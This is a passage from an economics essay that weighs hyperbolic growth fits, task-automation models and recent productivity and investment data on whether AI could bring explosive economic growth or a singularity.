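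He concludes that the long-run record points to a system that tends to diverge. If the historical pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI. Environmental damage, a pandemic, nuclear war or AI itself could instead cause a collapse. The record supports the prediction of an explosion much better than the possibility of a collapse. World output has stagnated for centuries at a time, but the data since 10,000 BCE contain nothing like the simulated crash, and his fitted model gives almost no chance of one when it starts from 2019 output. There are good reasons to worry about pandemics and nuclear war, but they come from what we know about viruses and weapons rather than from the output data.

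### A change of regime could go either way

Johansen and Sornette's view that a singularity foreshadows a change of regime has had one success, since population growth did change character. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, find that the 1960 doomsday curve fits about 290 years of population data well, and that the pattern has been reversed for the last six decades. They suggest that AI growth might follow the same course, with general limits on such systems preventing a catastrophe. The analogy is doubtful. Population left its curve largely because parents chose to have fewer children, and nothing similar happens to computer chips when they become more productive.

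The idea of a regime change is too broad to predict future growth, because slower growth, faster growth and collapse would all confirm it. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek ask a more useful question. They accept that physics rules out infinite output, and consider whether growth could resemble an explosion for some time before land or energy became scarce.

That period could be short but still very important. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) note in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and that towns and cities cover about 1.5% of habitable land. If output needed built-up land in fixed proportion, it could grow about 67-fold before towns and cities covered all habitable land. At 30% a year, that would take 16 years. By comparison, world output grew about 27-fold between 1913 and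 2019.

### Two centuries of better evidence

The strongest objection to using these fits to predict future growth is that the best data don't show the acceleration. American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with very little change in the trend. These figures come from records of production and prices, whereas those for the ancient world are largely guesses. They also describe an economy with factories, laboratories and small families, which is much more like the economy of the next few decades than ancient Egypt's was.

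Recent growth has been far slower than the fitted curve predicts. With Roodman's B of 0.55, the 27-fold rise in output after 1913 should have made the growth rate about six times higher. In the 2010s, the rate was less than twice what it was before 1913.

Economists surveyed about growth up to 2100 gave forecasts in line with the recent record. According to Davidson, they expected income per person to grow by 2.1% a year on average, and all of them thought it at least 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks because it showed the economists growth rates only for the 20th century and didn't mention advanced AI. They also rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

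Davidson relies more on the recent record when forecasting the near future, and increasingly on the long-run acceleration when forecasting further ahead. He points out that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year within decades. But a long record is relevant only if the process behind it still operates, and the loop between output and population has broken. The fitted dates are therefore obsolete as forecasts unless something restores the loop.

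### Could machines take the place of people?

Davidson's candidate is AI that can replace human workers in both production and research. More ideas would raise output, higher output would pay for more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas. These systems would have the same role as children in Kremer's model, and an economy can build them as fast as it can afford to.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work out how much automation this takes. In a simplified version of their model, the equations for output Y and technology A are

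Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

dA/dt = K^β·A^φ

K is capital, which includes the machines that run AI, and L is human labour, which stays constant, as does the number of human researchers. The exponent α stands for the share of tasks in ordinary production that machines can do, and β for their share of research tasks. Output pays for new capital. Growth then reaches a singularity if

β/[(1 − α)(1 − φ)] > 1

In the table, φ is either 0.5, an example value from the chapter, or −2.1, the estimate given earlier from American research since 1930.

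| Production automated (α) | Research automated (β) | φ | Left-hand side | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 33% | 100% | −2.1 | 0.5 | No |
| 70% | 100% | −2.1 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 90% | 25% | −2.1 | 0.8 | No |
| 90% | 50% | −2.1 | 1.6 | Yes |

If ideas are as hard to find as the American estimate implies, automating research is not enough on its own. Machines must also do more than two-thirds of the work in the rest of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu reach the same threshold, 68%, with slightly different equations. (The chapter's original proof contained a mistake, which the economist Philip Trammell found. Charles Jones's annotated copy refers readers to Trammell's correct proof and to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.)

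With research fully automated, Aghion and colleagues point out, the model is essentially a two-variable version of

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

This is the hyperbolic equation with φ in place of B, but it applies only once machines can do the work. The singularity therefore comes some years after machines reach that point, and doesn't come at all if they never do. A curve fitted to output since 10,000 BCE contains no information about when engineers will build such machines, so the agreement between Roodman's singularity date of 2047 and many AI forecasts is not evidence for either.

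The argument doesn't depend much on the ancient data. Davidson uses the long acceleration as evidence that a loop of this kind has worked before, but he also starts from models that economists designed for modern growth. When he lets capital replace labour in them, they typically produce explosive growth as well. If Guinnane is right that the early population figures are guesses, Davidson loses only some of his evidence for the loop.

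Growth could even become explosive without being hyperbolic. In one calculation, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that technology never improves and that AI workers are cheap to add. They estimate that matching the computing power of one human brain would cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. An economy that invested a fifth of its output could then grow by 30% a year. That growth would be exponential, with no singularity. The result is very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain does ten times as much computing, the economy would have to invest all of its output to grow that fast at those prices.

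### What could hold growth back

The table assumes that machines can replace scarce human labour fairly easily. If tasks depend on one another more strictly, the slowest one limits the whole economy. Economists call a version of this problem Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that industries with rapid productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that are hard to improve take up a larger share. Aghion and colleagues conclude that when tasks depend on one another this strictly, a singularity requires machines to do every task.

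Even complete automation might not be enough, because laws of nature limit some tasks. Computers became roughly a hundred billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, but power stations improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits how much more they can improve. Research might also be as hard for AI as it is for people, because AI would be better at finding new ideas but would not increase the number available to find.

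Erdil and Besiroglu reply that a bottleneck can prevent a singularity and still allow a very large boom. Suppose machines do all but a fraction f of tasks at negligible cost, and people concentrate on the rest. With a moderately strict dependence between tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/f². If people are still needed for a tenth of tasks, output grows 100-fold, equivalent to more than 17 years of growth at 30%. With stricter dependence and a quarter of tasks left to people, output grows only eightfold, and if that took several decades, growth would never be explosive. The result also depends on almost unlimited machine labour, although they estimate that the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

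They consider regulation, scarce land and energy, slow automation and unreliable AI, and judge each unlikely to prevent explosive growth. On regulation, for example, they cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got around the bans for decades, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s. But England was only trying to stop others from catching up, so the case is weaker evidence on whether governments could jointly restrain a technology they all feared.

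Even if each obstacle to explosive growth is unlikely to prevent it, there can be a substantial chance that at least one will. Erdil and Besiroglu think the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about even, but they warn against confidence in that number because it is based on applying economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. Davidson also considers explosive growth plausible but far from certain, and thinks stagnation is highly plausible too.

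### Looking for signs in economic statistics

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, derived six tests and looked for early evidence of a singularity in American data. In his model, computers and software keep improving and can easily replace labour. Their share of the economy rises towards 100%, and the growth rate rises exponentially without limit. Output is still finite on every date. By "singularity" he means the point at which growth passes 20% a year.

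| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Can capital easily replace labour? | Unclear |
| Is productivity growth rising? | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, but on trend it reaches 80% only in about 2100 |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | No |
| Are computers and software a rising share of capital? | Yes, but on trend the singularity is over a century away |
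| Is hidden progress in computing raising productivity in other industries? | No |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The tests are good at showing that an explosion has not begun, but less good at ruling out a later one. The two dates come from extending past trends at their existing speed, but the theory says those trends should accelerate. In his own simulation, growth takes about 70 years to become spectacular.

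The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now repeats such tests every month. In July 2026 it found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". It also cautions that even positive indicators would not prove that explosive growth was coming.

Economists disagree about what the latest figures mean. Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in February 2026 that the productivity take-off from AI was finally visible. He estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). His evidence was that the economy kept growing while adding very few jobs, though this could have other causes. But The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that only 5.7% of working hours in mid-2025 involved generative AI. Even if AI made those hours a third more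 productive, the result would be a one-time rise in output per hour of less than 2%.

The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasters expected them to spend about twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* calculates what the firms would have to expect for this spending to make sense. In their model, each of two years brings a 50% chance of a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, this raises average economic growth from 2% to 7%. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, thinks the spending is not sensible and treats it as a bubble that will end because AI's effect on productivity will disappoint.

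These economists argue about jobs, hours and investment without relying on a hyperbola. Any evidence that the feedback loop has been restored would have to appear in those three areas.

The lack of a clear acceleration so far is what sceptics would expect, but it is only weak evidence against a future explosion, because productivity growth would probably also look ordinary early in a process that later became explosive. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, output is proportional to 1/f², where f is the share of tasks not yet automated. Automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by only 23%, but going from 80% to 90% automation quadruples it.
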